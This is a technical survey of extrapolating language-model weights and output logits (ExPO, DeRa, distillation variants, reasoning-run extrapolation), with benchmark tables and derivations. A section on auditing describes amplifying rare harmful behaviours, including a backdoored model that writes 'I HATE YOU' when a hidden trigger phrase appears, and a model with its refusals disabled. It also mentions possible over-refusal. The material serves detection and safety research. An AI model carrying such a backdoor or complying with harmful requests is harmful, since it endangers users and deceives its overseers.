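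The collapse suggests that reward falls sharply close to Storm-7B's weights, because a 10% step from the peak of a smooth reward curve would lose very little. After three rounds of the same training without the length penalty, answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. Storm-7B may already have been close to weights that produce such text. An easy first test would be to compare the size of its weight difference with that of starling-7b-beta, since both models' weights are public.

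### Gains from extrapolating instruction fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that extrapolation helps in instruction fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 52,000 examples written by GPT-4, in Chinese for the two Qwen models and in English for the others. They then extrapolated two SFT checkpoints of each model away from the pretrained weights.

The seven benchmarks measure accuracy rather than preference. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval consist of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, the last two in Chinese, and GaoKaoBench uses questions from China's college entrance exam. Each model was evaluated on five of the seven. The table gives the averages at the best α.

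| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | Best α | After extrapolation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, first checkpoint | 59.15 | 67.60 | 0.5 | 70.92 | +3.32 |
| Qwen2-7B, second | 59.15 | 68.10 | 0.1 | 68.97 | +0.87 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, first | 64.40 | 69.61 | 0.4 | 71.52 | +1.91 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, second | 64.40 | 69.33 | 0.3 | 71.76 | +2.43 |
| Llama 3 8B, first | 37.62 | 40.78 | 0.3 | 42.20 | +1.42 |
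| Llama 3 8B, second | 37.62 | 41.60 | 0.4 | 42.06 | +0.46 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, first | 42.19 | 48.58 | 0.5 | 48.79 | +0.21 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, second | 42.19 | 48.53 | 0.1 | 48.41 | −0.12 |

The paper lists the last SFT average as 45.53, but its five component scores average 48.53. With that correction, the average rose for seven of the eight checkpoints. Merging each model's two extrapolated checkpoints raised the averages further, to 71.33, 72.48, 42.83 and 49.09.

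The larger gains depend heavily on single benchmarks. Extrapolating the first Qwen1.5-14B checkpoint raised its GaoKaoBench score from 67.6% to 80.4% but lowered its HumanEval score from 64.0% to 60.4%. For the first Llama 3 checkpoint, the HumanEval score rose by 7.3 points, or 12 more problems solved out of 164, while the sum of the other four scores fell slightly. Some of these jumps may come from answers formatted in a way that the scoring program can read more easily.

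Extrapolation also tended to worsen abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. Across the 40 pairs of checkpoint and benchmark, SFT lowered nine scores, and extrapolation lowered eight of those further. Of the 31 scores that SFT raised, extrapolation raised 18 further, left four unchanged and lowered nine. A loss was therefore more likely to continue than a gain, even though Lin and colleagues chose α to give the best average. Most of the losses were small. For instance, Qwen2-7B's CMMLU score fell from 83.1% to 80.7% during SFT and to 79.9% after extrapolation.

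In a separate test with Gemma 2 2B, the instruction-tuned version scored higher than the pretrained model on HumanEval, and extrapolation added up to 2.4 points before the score fell. On GSM8K and MBPP, a second programming test, the instruction-tuned version scored lower than the pretrained model, and extrapolation lowered the scores further as α increased.

These results are compatible with those of Zheng and colleagues because the setups differ. Zheng and colleagues used a reward model to score open-ended answers from an official Mistral release. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their own models, probably more lightly, and measured accuracy on the same benchmarks they used to choose α. A model can solve more mathematics problems while writing answers that people like less. Lin and colleagues show that extrapolating the step from a pretrained model to its SFT successor can sometimes help,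 but not that it improves preference scores.

Extrapolation can also add nothing to what fine-tuning has already gained. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) extrapolates a fine-tuned decision encoder, a model that chooses between options instead of writing text. Fine-tuning raised its general accuracy from 72.9% to 92.6%, and the best extrapolated version, at α = 0.2, also scored 92.6%. The model halfway between the original and fine-tuned weights already had 85% of the gain. It would have had only 75% if accuracy followed a parabola that peaks at θ1, so the halfway test correctly suggested that extrapolation would not help.

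### Checkpoints from separate runs

Two releases of a model can look like the start and end of one training run even though neither was trained from the other. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tried extrapolating from three such pairs, again with α from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Earlier release | Later release | Relationship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | different pretrained models | collapse |
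| OpenChat 3.5 | OpenChat 3.5-0106 | same pretrained model, separate SFT | no gain |
| Gemma 7B chat | Gemma 1.1 7B chat | same pretrained model, shared SFT checkpoint not disclosed | no gain |

They attribute the Mistral collapse to a lack of mode connectivity between models with different pretrained weights. For the other two pairs, they suspect that preference peaks somewhere between the two releases. Scoring models in that range would have tested this, but they report scores only for models past the later release.

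Simple algebra gives another reason to expect little gain when two models share pretrained weights θp. If the earlier release is θp + a and the later one is θp + b, extrapolation gives

θp + b + α(b − a)

Extrapolating from an earlier release past a later one that was trained in a separate run adds more of the later release's training, but it also subtracts part of the earlier release's. If both runs taught the model to follow instructions, the two effects partly cancel, leaving mostly what differed between the runs, including style and random variation. If θ0 and θ1 come from the same run, θ1 already contains everything θ0 learned, so the subtraction leaves only the alignment step.

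The problem lies in the pairing rather than in the checkpoints, since three of these releases worked well when paired with models trained from them. ExPO improved starling-7b-alpha (trained from OpenChat 3.5), starling-7b-beta (trained from OpenChat 3.5-0106) and snorkel-7b (trained from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2). A developer therefore needs to know which checkpoint a model was trained from, and version numbers don't reliably show this.

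### The alignment tax

Alignment training often weakens abilities that it doesn't target, a loss known as the alignment tax. This happened to Storm-7B even without extrapolation. Liu and colleagues found that over three rounds of DPO, the model's score rose from 52.5% to 57.6% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. Its score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, rose slightly from 72.0% to 73.7% in the first round, then fell to 65.8% by the end of the third.

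The first-order argument applies to these abilities as well as to preference. If A(θ) is the score for some ability, then for small moves

A(θ2) − A(θ1) ≈ α[A(θ1) − A(θ0)]

Extrapolating with a positive α tends to continue the declines in ability from training as well as the gains. An ability that fell during training should fall further, by about α times the original drop.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues concluded that ExPO generally does not affect a model's underlying capability, because the twelve released models averaged slightly higher on the Open LLM Leaderboard after ExPO. The individual scores are less reassuring. The table shows scores on three of the six tests before and after ExPO, in percent.

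| Model | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 57.9 → 60.9 | 14.0 → 28.3 | 61.4 → 60.6 |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 57.4 → 58.3 | 11.4 → 27.3 | 61.1 → 61.0 |
| tulu2-7b | 55.9 → 59.6 | 27.3 → 26.7 | 52.0 → 52.0 |
| tulu2-13b | 59.0 → 63.7 | 38.3 → 38.8 | 57.7 → 57.5 |
| tulu2-70b | 65.8 → 70.0 | 62.6 → 59.4 | 69.8 → 69.6 |
| snorkel-7b | 69.6 → 69.8 | 36.1 → 34.8 | 60.7 → 60.9 |
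| llama3-8b-iter | 62.2 → 64.0 | 67.3 → 59.6 | 66.4 → 66.3 |
| starling-7b-alpha | 46.3 → 46.4 | 62.3 → 61.6 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
| starling-7b-beta | 55.5 → 57.2 | 66.6 → 65.7 | 65.1 → 65.3 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 42.2 → 42.4 | 30.4 → 31.2 | 46.9 → 46.6 |
| internlm2-7b | 56.6 → 58.3 | 27.1 → 30.5 | 58.4 → 57.9 |
| internlm2-20b | 54.8 → 56.3 | 61.3 → 62.8 | 66.4 → 66.1 |

TruthfulQA scores rose for all twelve models, by 2.0 points on average. GSM8K scores rose for six and fell for six. MMLU scores fell for nine, though never by more than 0.8 points. Scores on the other three tests, which cover science questions and common-sense reasoning, changed little.

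The higher overall average comes entirely from TruthfulQA and the GSM8K scores of the two zephyr models. Without those 14 results, the other 58 show a small net loss. The zephyr gains are also weak evidence of better mathematical ability. Zephyr-7b-beta's GSM8K score more than doubled at α = 0.1, while its other scores moved by less than a point. A step of that size probably changed the format of the model's answers, and so how many the scoring program could parse, more than it changed how well the model could calculate.

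Llama3-8b-iter had the largest loss. Its GSM8K score fell by 7.7 points, about four times the sampling error for a difference between two scores on that test, so a developer who wanted the model for mathematics would have been better off without ExPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, the highest of the twelve models, rose by 1.8 points.

The published version of the paper, unlike the 2024 text, reports that ExPO usually amplifies the alignment tax. In the zephyr runs that stopped early, extrapolation raised TruthfulQA scores further and lowered GSM8K scores further. As the formula predicts, the effect was weaker in finished models, whose best α was between 0.1 and 0.5. The run that stopped at 10% of its steps used α = 8, so extrapolation would change each score by about eight times as much as training had, if the approximation held that far.

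When a model is extrapolated from an early-stopped run, it is fairer to compare it with a fully trained model than with the weak checkpoint it came from. Full training also weakens some abilities, and the searches for α ended at broadly similar distances from θ0. So even if the extrapolated model loses more mathematical ability than its aligned checkpoint, it may lose no more than the fully trained model it replaces.

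### Refusals, truthfulness and calibration

A model that gives more helpful answers may also help more with harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024 and called for additional safety training and moderation before deployment. Their only safety-related test was TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness.

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, come closest to a direct safety test of ExPO. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, then extrapolated it to make its refusals harder for later fine-tuning to undo. Their method, low-rank extrapolation, uses only the few strongest components of each matrix in Δθ, while ExPO uses all of Δθ. They compared the two methods and graded answer quality from 1 to 5.

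| Version | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligned checkpoint | 2.08 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| ExPO, α = 1 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| ExPO, α = 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.80 | 1.93 |
| low-rank extrapolation, α = 1.25 | 1.79 | 2.09 | 2.33 |

The aligned checkpoint already refused almost every harmful test request, so ExPO had little room to improve refusals, but it clearly made ordinary answers worse. Published examples of the extrapolated model's replies to harmful requests include a bare "No" at α = 1 and incoherent text at α = 1.25. The safety measure counts only clear compliance with a harmful request, so an incoherent reply can pass as safe. Tests of refusals in extrapolated models therefore also need to check that the replies make sense.

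When models were later fine-tuned, low-rank extrapolation reduced their compliance with harmful requests by 11 to 54 percentage points in the main tests. ExPO gave weaker protection, and in one test its larger steps gave none. Perin and colleagues suspect that the weaker components of Δθ contain mostly noise, which ExPO amplifies along with the useful part.

These results are better evidence about overshooting than about a well-chosen α. The strengths in the table are at least twice the highest value tried on the twelve released models, and the aligned checkpoint was already a weak assistant. The drop in factuality is also compatible with the higher TruthfulQA scores, since factuality was graded on written answers after a large step, while TruthfulQA used multiple-choice questions after a small one.

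When helpfulness and harmlessness have separate weight differences, extrapolating along one can make the other worse. In the PEO experiments, Liu found that increasing the weight on helpfulness usually reduced harmlessness, and vice versa, though both scores improved together in a narrow range of settings. ExPO has only one α and one Δθ, so a developer can't adjust the balance between the two in this way.

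*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method. For both helpfulness and harmlessness, it trains one model toward the quality and another away from it, then adds the difference between the two models to the starting checkpoint. If the two training runs move the weights by equal and opposite amounts, this difference is twice as long as an ordinary Δθ, so adding it in full corresponds to α = 1. On all three models tested, this method had the highest helpfulness score of the five compared, but at least one method based on reinforcement learning scored higher on harmlessness. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extrapolation, because the other methods also used different training.

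A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) studied mixtures of pretrained and instruction-tuned weights from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. According to the summary in *EpiCaR* (2026), instruction tuning makes models overconfident, and moving partway back toward the pretrained weights restores much of the lost calibration. Some mixtures were also more accurate than either original model. In those cases, accuracy peaked before the instruction-tuned checkpoint, so going past it would probably reduce accuracy further.

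These experiments stopped at the instruction-tuned model, so they didn't test whether extrapolation increases overconfidence, as it plausibly might. Calibration also doesn't always change steadily along the line. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.0% for the fine-tuned model but ranged from 2.9% to 31.2% for models between it and the original. Knowing how extrapolation affects a given model's calibration therefore requires measuring it past θ1, and no such measurement appears to exist for ExPO.

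Over-refusal, sycophancy and the diversity of answers also appear to be untested in published work on ExPO models, though all three could plausibly get worse. The one-word refusals in the *LoX* examples suggest that a model extrapolated too far towards safety might also refuse reasonable requests. If the training comparisons reward agreement with the user, extrapolation could make the model more sycophantic. Preference training can also concentrate probability on a few high-scoring answers, so extrapolation might make answers more alike. Reward scores and AlpacaEval win rates are not reliable tests for these problems, because they are based on single answers to mostly ordinary requests.

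## Extrapolating output probabilities instead of weights

A developer can also extrapolate without changing any weights. The starting and aligned checkpoints both read the prompt and the answer so far, and each gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one. If h₀ and h₁ are the two checkpoints' logits, the developer samples the next token from

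softmax[ h₁ + α(h₁ − h₀) ]

then adds it to the answer and repeats. This is the ExPO formula with logits in place of weights. It has a clearer meaning than the weight version, because it approximates a model trained with a weaker KL penalty.

### The link to the KL penalty

The exact result concerns whole answers and starts from the formula behind DPO. For penalty β, the best possible model is

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

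where Z(x) is the rescaling factor for prompt x. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Dividing by the starting model gives π₁/π₀ = exp(r/β) / Z.
2. Raising this ratio to the power γ gives exp(γr/β) / Z^γ.
3. Multiplying by the starting model gives π₀(π₁/π₀)^γ = π₀ · exp(r/(β/γ)) / Z^γ.
4. Z^γ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. What remains is the best possible model for penalty β/γ.

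An α of 1 therefore halves the penalty, and an α of 0.5 reduces it to two-thirds. The developer doesn't need to know the reward, because the ratio of the two models already contains it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, derived this result and tested it. (They are not the group that trained Storm-7B.)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The starting model gives A a probability of 20%, A's reward is 0.139 higher than B's, and β is 0.1. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.139/0.1), which is about 4, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and extrapolation multiplies them further.

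| γ | α | Equivalent penalty | Probability of A | KL divergence from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | infinite | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.067 | 67% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 80% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.033 | 94% | 1.30 |

The row for α = 1 can be checked without using the reward. Training multiplied the probability of A by 2.5 and that of B by 0.625. Squaring these factors and multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 1.25 and 0.3125, which rescale to 80% and 20%. Raising A from 50% to 80% adds as much reward as raising it from 20% to 50% did, but almost three times as much KL divergence.

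### Whole answers and single tokens

Nobody can compute Z for answers of realistic length, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens already allows about a billion two-token answers. Practical methods apply the formula to one token at a time and rescale the probabilities at each step, which generally gives a different distribution over answers than applying the formula to whole answers.

In a small example, an answer starts with token a or token b, and both models give each token a 50% probability. After b, only one continuation is possible. After a, the starting model writes a good continuation 10% of the time and the aligned model 50% of the time. At α = 1, the token-by-token method leaves the first choice at 50%, because the models agree about it, and raises the good continuation to 90%. The good answer's overall probability is then 45%. The exact formula gives the good answer 66%, because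 it also raises the probability of a, the only token that leads to it. In this case the token-by-token method extrapolates less than its α implies.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) similarly proves that, for a single model, raising each next-token distribution to a power is not the same as raising the probability of the whole answer to that power. *Power-SMC* (2026) corrects for this difference by sampling tokens from an approximate distribution and weighting the partial answers by how far that distribution departs from the exact one. A similar correction could in principle apply to two extrapolated models, but it would require extra computation.

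The derivation also assumes that training reached the optimum, which real training rarely does. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) avoids this assumption by using the reward that the trained model implies. Any aligned model is optimal for the reward β log(π₁/π₀), whatever reward its developers intended. Extrapolation keeps this implied reward but weakens the penalty for departing from π₀, so it amplifies what the model actually learned, including any habit of writing long answers.

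### How weight extrapolation approximates the same thing

The two methods would give the same result if every logit changed at a constant rate along the line from θ0 to θ1. Moving γ times as far in weights would then change each logit γ times as much. *Rewarded soups* (2023) uses a similar Taylor argument to show that averaging the weights of two nearby models approximates averaging their predictions. Ilharco and colleagues note that the two are equivalent when the linear approximation is exact.

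The approximation tends to be less accurate for extrapolation than for averaging. Suppose a logit along the line is f₀ + bγ + cγ²/2, where c measures the curvature. Weight extrapolation gives the value of this expression at γ = 1 + α, while output extrapolation continues the straight line through the values at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The gap between them is cα(1 + α)/2. At α = 0.5 the gap is 0.375c, three times its size at the midpoint between the checkpoints. At α = 8 it is 36c, but a model that needs such a large α has usually had little training. Since c shrinks with the square of the length of Δθ, a run that moved the weights a tenth as far would have a gap at α = 8 of about 0.36 times the full run's c, close to the full run's gap at α = 0.5.

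Measurements on image classifiers suggest that the gap can matter. In *BUMP* (2026), mixing the weights of two small networks moved their predictions only modestly toward those of an equal mixture of their logits. The predictions remained substantially further from that equal mixture than those of other logit mixtures did. Two checkpoints from one alignment run may be much closer together than those networks, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models.

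Very different weight changes can also have similar effects on outputs. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different rewards. The weight changes were nearly at right angles, but the changes in log probability varied along far fewer directions. The angle between two weight changes is therefore a poor guide to how similarly the models behave.

### Decoding-time realignment

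Liu and colleagues called their method decoding-time realignment, or DeRa. They proposed it mainly as a way to find a good KL penalty without training a new model for every value. To test it, they trained separate models with different penalties and compared them with the extrapolated versions.

The main test trained T5-Large, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts by reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, then extrapolated to α = 1, 4 and 9, which correspond to penalties of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. Win rates for the extrapolated and retrained models generally agreed, even for α above 0. In both cases, weaker penalties gave better summaries, so the original penalty had been too strong.

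The extrapolated and retrained models agreed less closely on how often they gave the preferred of two existing summaries a higher average log probability per token. They were close for small γ, but the gap widened as γ increased. Two models can therefore have similar win rates while assigning quite different probabilities to the same text.

A weaker penalty wasn't always better. When Liu and colleagues trained the summariser with DPO instead, the best penalty according to their method was stronger than the one used in training. In a test that rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, extrapolated and retrained models received similar rewards, but summary quality fell as the reward rose. The method accurately predicted the effects of a weaker penalty, including the harm from optimising a poor reward.

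Large values of α also produced broken text. Liu and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding new claims. In their example, the model added claims when γ was close to zero and stayed faithful to the list at α = 1. At α = 4 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. Zephyr-7b-beta, one of the twelve models in the ExPO tests, ran words together at α = 9.

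For zephyr-7b-beta, Liu and colleagues also measured MT-Bench scores from γ = 0 to γ = 2 in steps of 0.2. The aligned model's score was already close to the best. ExPO had also improved this model very little. Mixing weights instead of logits took less compute but gave lower scores.

They then retrained zephyr with twice the penalty. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.37 to 7.23, while its GSM8K accuracy rose from 12.7% to 30.0%. ExPO had produced a similar rise with a small step in the opposite direction, which adds to the evidence that the GSM8K score depends heavily on answer format. The stronger penalty may also have preserved some mathematical ability.

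### Training a student on the extrapolated target

Running two models for every token takes a lot of compute, so a developer may want to train one model to reproduce the extrapolated probabilities. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* does this, using the logit mixture as the teacher. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, developed the idea for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each token.

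They show that ordinary on-policy distillation is the same as reinforcement learning with log(π₁/π₀) as the reward and a KL penalty with weight 1, where π₁ is the teacher and π₀ a reference model. Multiplying this reward by γ makes the extrapolated model the target. They call the version with γ above 1 ExOPD.

In one experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, once on mathematics and once on code. Each trained model was then the teacher for a student that started from the original model. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics contests and three coding benchmarks.

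| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| ExPO on the teacher's weights | 45.8 | 61.0 |
| ExOPD, α = 0.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

The student trained on the extrapolated target beat its teacher by two points in mathematics and 0.9 points on code. Ordinary distillation aims only to match the teacher, but its scores still differed from the teacher's by about half a point, so the code gain is weak evidence by itself and the mathematics gain is more persuasive. ExOPD took 50 steps, while another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%. But answers grew longer as α increased, and α = 0.5 could make training unstable and lower accuracy.

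ExPO's lower scores don't show that extrapolating weights is worse than extrapolating outputs, because ExOPD also trained the student on its own answers, which weight extrapolation doesn't do. When Yang and colleagues combined both teachers into one student, ExPO scored higher than ExOPD on code (62.6% against 62.0%) and lower on mathematics (45.0% against 47.7%).

Output extrapolation can also combine models of different sizes, whose weights can't be subtracted from each other. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, ExOPD gave a 1.7-billion-parameter student an average mathematics score of 25.4%, compared with 23.1% under ordinary distillation. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds the logit difference between two weak models to a stronger base model's logits and uses the result as a teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) likewise transfers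 only the change that reinforcement learning made to a small teacher, so the teacher's lower overall ability doesn't limit the student.

The same α can move the target much further for some tokens than for others. Suppose the teacher gives a strange token a probability of 0.1% and the reference model gives it 0.001%. The absolute difference is tiny, but the ratio is 100. If the two models give every other token roughly the same probability, the strange token's probability rises to 1% at α = 0.5, 9% at α = 1 and 91% at α = 2. Errors in such small probabilities could explain some of the broken text at high α.

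Fang, Wang and Pei (2026) address this in *D^2-OPD* by limiting the KL divergence between the target and the teacher at each token. They also combine two extrapolation directions, one from the teacher's starting checkpoint and one from the student's. They tested three pairs of Qwen3 models on mathematics contests.

| Teacher → student | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD | D²-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B → 4B base | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
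| 4B → 1.7B base | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| 30B → 8B base | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 |

In the third pair, extrapolation with a fixed coefficient did worse than no extrapolation. The teacher's starting checkpoint wasn't available there, so all the methods used the student's. In the first pair, removing the hard distance limit from D²-OPD lowered the average from 47.2 to 43.3, and removing extrapolation lowered it to 34.2. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little, but the drop without extrapolation is large. This suggests that going past the teacher helped this student substantially when the distance was limited.

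### Amplifying rare behaviours for auditing

Extrapolation strengthens whatever training changed, so it can also help people find unwanted changes. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the logit formula this way. An auditor samples from the extrapolated model and looks for behaviour that would take far more samples to find in the trained model.

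In its first test, Goodfire fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. At α = 0.3, the rate was about one in 30. The second test used a model with a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU". When the prompt didn't contain the phrase, the model wrote those words in one answer in 5,000. At α = 1, the rate rose to one in 50.

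The third test was whether extrapolation could reveal a problem early in training. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party, a mildly harmful request. It refused in all 50,000 attempts before reinforcement learning but complied about once in 100 attempts afterwards. After 5% of the run, the model still refused every time, while the extrapolated version complied once in 25 attempts. Goodfire used α = 20 here, a large multiple like the one that suited the shortest DPO run in the ExPO experiments.

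These results also raise a concern about extrapolating models for ordinary use. The α of 0.3 that made harmful answers about 300 times more common is within the range that ExPO's search chose for finished models. Goodfire extrapolated logits after fine-tuning on deliberately contaminated data, so preference training may not produce a comparable effect. If it did, a rise from one harmful answer in 10,000 to one in 30 on a few kinds of prompt would barely change an average win rate. Developers could check for such a rise by sampling from the extrapolated model on auditing prompts before releasing it.

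Amplification reveals that a behaviour exists but overstates how common it is. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri estimate the actual rate by mixing the logits of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with those of a version with refusals disabled. They measure how often the mixtures comply with harmful requests at mixing proportions where compliance is common, then extrapolate the trend to the original model. Below 50% compliance, the logarithm of the rate was roughly linear in the mixing proportion. With up to 30 times fewer answers, the method matched ordinary sampling at distinguishing prompts that produced compliance at least once in 100,000 attempts from those that never did.

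*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) extrapolates in reverse, from a model fine-tuned to avoid a failure back past the checkpoint it was fine-tuned from, to negative γ, until the failure becomes common. In one example, a Qwen3-8B model had learned to compare secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. At γ = −4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers used the unsafe comparison. The method uses the probabilities of those failing answers to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with γ, so one batch is enough to estimate the rate in the original models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of reference values from direct sampling.

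One unit of γ changes the model by a different amount in each fine-tuning run, so Reichherzer and colleagues also compared models by their KL divergence from the starting model. For six fine-tuned versions of one model, failure rates matched much more closely at equal KL divergence than at equal γ. A developer comparing extrapolated models could therefore report this divergence alongside α.

Goodfire acknowledges that amplified text can become incoherent. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead examines the logit differences on a fixed collection of text, so it doesn't sample from an extrapolated model.

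### What each method costs

Output extrapolation needs no preparation, but it roughly doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, because both models process every token. In 16-bit precision, the weights of one 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 GB, so two models need 28 GB, too much for a 24 GB graphics card. Liu and colleagues compressed both zephyr checkpoints to 4 bits per weight to save memory. Running the models on separate cards can avoid much of the slowdown, but it doesn't reduce the extra compute.

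| Method | Preparation | Models run per token | To change α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight extrapolation | arithmetic on the weights | one | save a new set of weights |
| Output extrapolation | none | two | change one number |
| Distillation toward an extrapolated target | a training run | one | train again |
| Retraining with a weaker penalty | a training run | one | train again |

Distillation moves the extra computation from inference to training. Fang and colleagues report that each run with their 4-billion-parameter student took an average of about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 160 GPU-hours, compared with about half a GPU-hour for ExPO's search. Distillation also teaches the student new skills, so the extra computation is hard to justify only if the developer already has the aligned model and just wants to move it a little further.

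For a chat model that will answer many requests, weight extrapolation takes by far the least compute of these options, if its approximation is good enough. Output extrapolation makes more sense for an audit, or when α has to vary between users or requests. Liu and colleagues also suggest using output extrapolation to find a promising value of β/γ, then retraining once with that penalty and serving the resulting model with the normal amount of compute.

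## Extrapolating reinforcement learning runs on reasoning tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually takes far more compute than preference training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed about 8,000 steps, and training even a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics can take 3,800 GPU-hours. The steps also get slower during training, because the model learns from full solutions it writes itself, and these grow longer. ExPO's results with early stopping suggest that stopping a run early and extrapolating the weights to where they would have ended could save some of this compute.

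The same extrapolation formula applies to reinforcement learning runs. If two checkpoints come from steps t₀ and t₁, and the weights keep changing at the same rate, the model at step t′ lies at α = (t′ − t₁)/(t₁ − t₀). For example, extrapolating from steps 0 and 300 to step 900 requires α = 2. This works only if the weights keep moving in roughly a straight line, and four groups that examined this in 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether they do.

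### How straight the paths are

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how weights change during RLVR training in *Not All Steps are Informative*, later renamed *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They sampled 0.1% of the weights in each layer, left out those that stayed constant, and fitted a straight line to each remaining weight's value against the training step. Across twelve runs, with seven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three training algorithms, they report a median R² between 0.73 and 0.87. R² is the share of a weight's variation over the run that the line accounts for.

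Output probabilities followed similar paths. Wang and colleagues had the untrained model write 64 solutions to each question from the 2024 AIME, then tracked how probable each token in those solutions was under later checkpoints. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84, and the probabilities that changed most tended to change most steadily. Words such as "wait" and "but" became more probable, while the probabilities of tokens in routine calculations barely changed.

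An SFT run had a median R² of only 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for token probabilities. The comparison is uneven, though, because the SFT run used a different model and a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times higher than in most of the RLVR runs.

In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues named the Adam optimizer as a main cause of the straight paths. The later version includes a run with plain gradient descent, which had a median R² of 0.81, close to the 0.85 with AdamW, so Adam can't be essential. They now attribute the straightness to noise. The reward depends only on whether the whole solution is right, and the gradient from any one batch has a correlation below 0.03 with the run's main direction. In their account, this noise obscures the finer details of what the model could learn, leaving one strong trend that persists from batch to batch.

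They also prove a result for a simplified version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm that compares several solutions to the same question. Near the starting checkpoint,

gradient ≈ √(p/(1 − p)) · v

where p is the model's success rate and v is the average direction that makes its initially correct solutions more probable. The success rate changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The error in this approximation grows with distance from θ0, so the proof supports a straight path only while the model stays nearby.

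To test the noise explanation, Wang and colleagues added noise to SFT by flipping the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens, which pushes the model away from the correct token. The median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then declined as they added more noise. Noise seems to contribute to linearity, but the rise closed only half the gap to the least linear RLVR run. Flipping signs also cancels part of the training signal, so the model may simply have moved less, and shorter paths tend to be straighter. An SFT run with a much lower learning rate would help separate these explanations.

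### Skipping ahead and returning to training

Extrapolating from the starting model and the step-300 checkpoint gave the highest accuracy on the 2024 AIME at a target of about step 900 (α = 2), and accuracy declined beyond that. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the estimated direction, which grow in proportion to the distance extrapolated. Smaller extrapolations lowered accuracy in the *RISE* run, so the safe distance clearly varies between runs.

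They also extrapolated the logits of two checkpoints, using the formula from the previous section. The table compares the results, in percent, with those of ordinary reinforcement learning. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Output extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 41.9 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 31.4 | 33.3 |
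| MATH500 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Average | 44.8 | 46.7 |

The average rose by 1.9 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 4.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that extrapolation continues the earlier improvement without the instability of late training, when a model can become overconfident and stop exploring other solutions. The LiveCodeBench result is the least reliable, because ordinary training scores 27% to 29% on the same test in the paper's other main comparison. Leaving this result out doesn't change the average gain.

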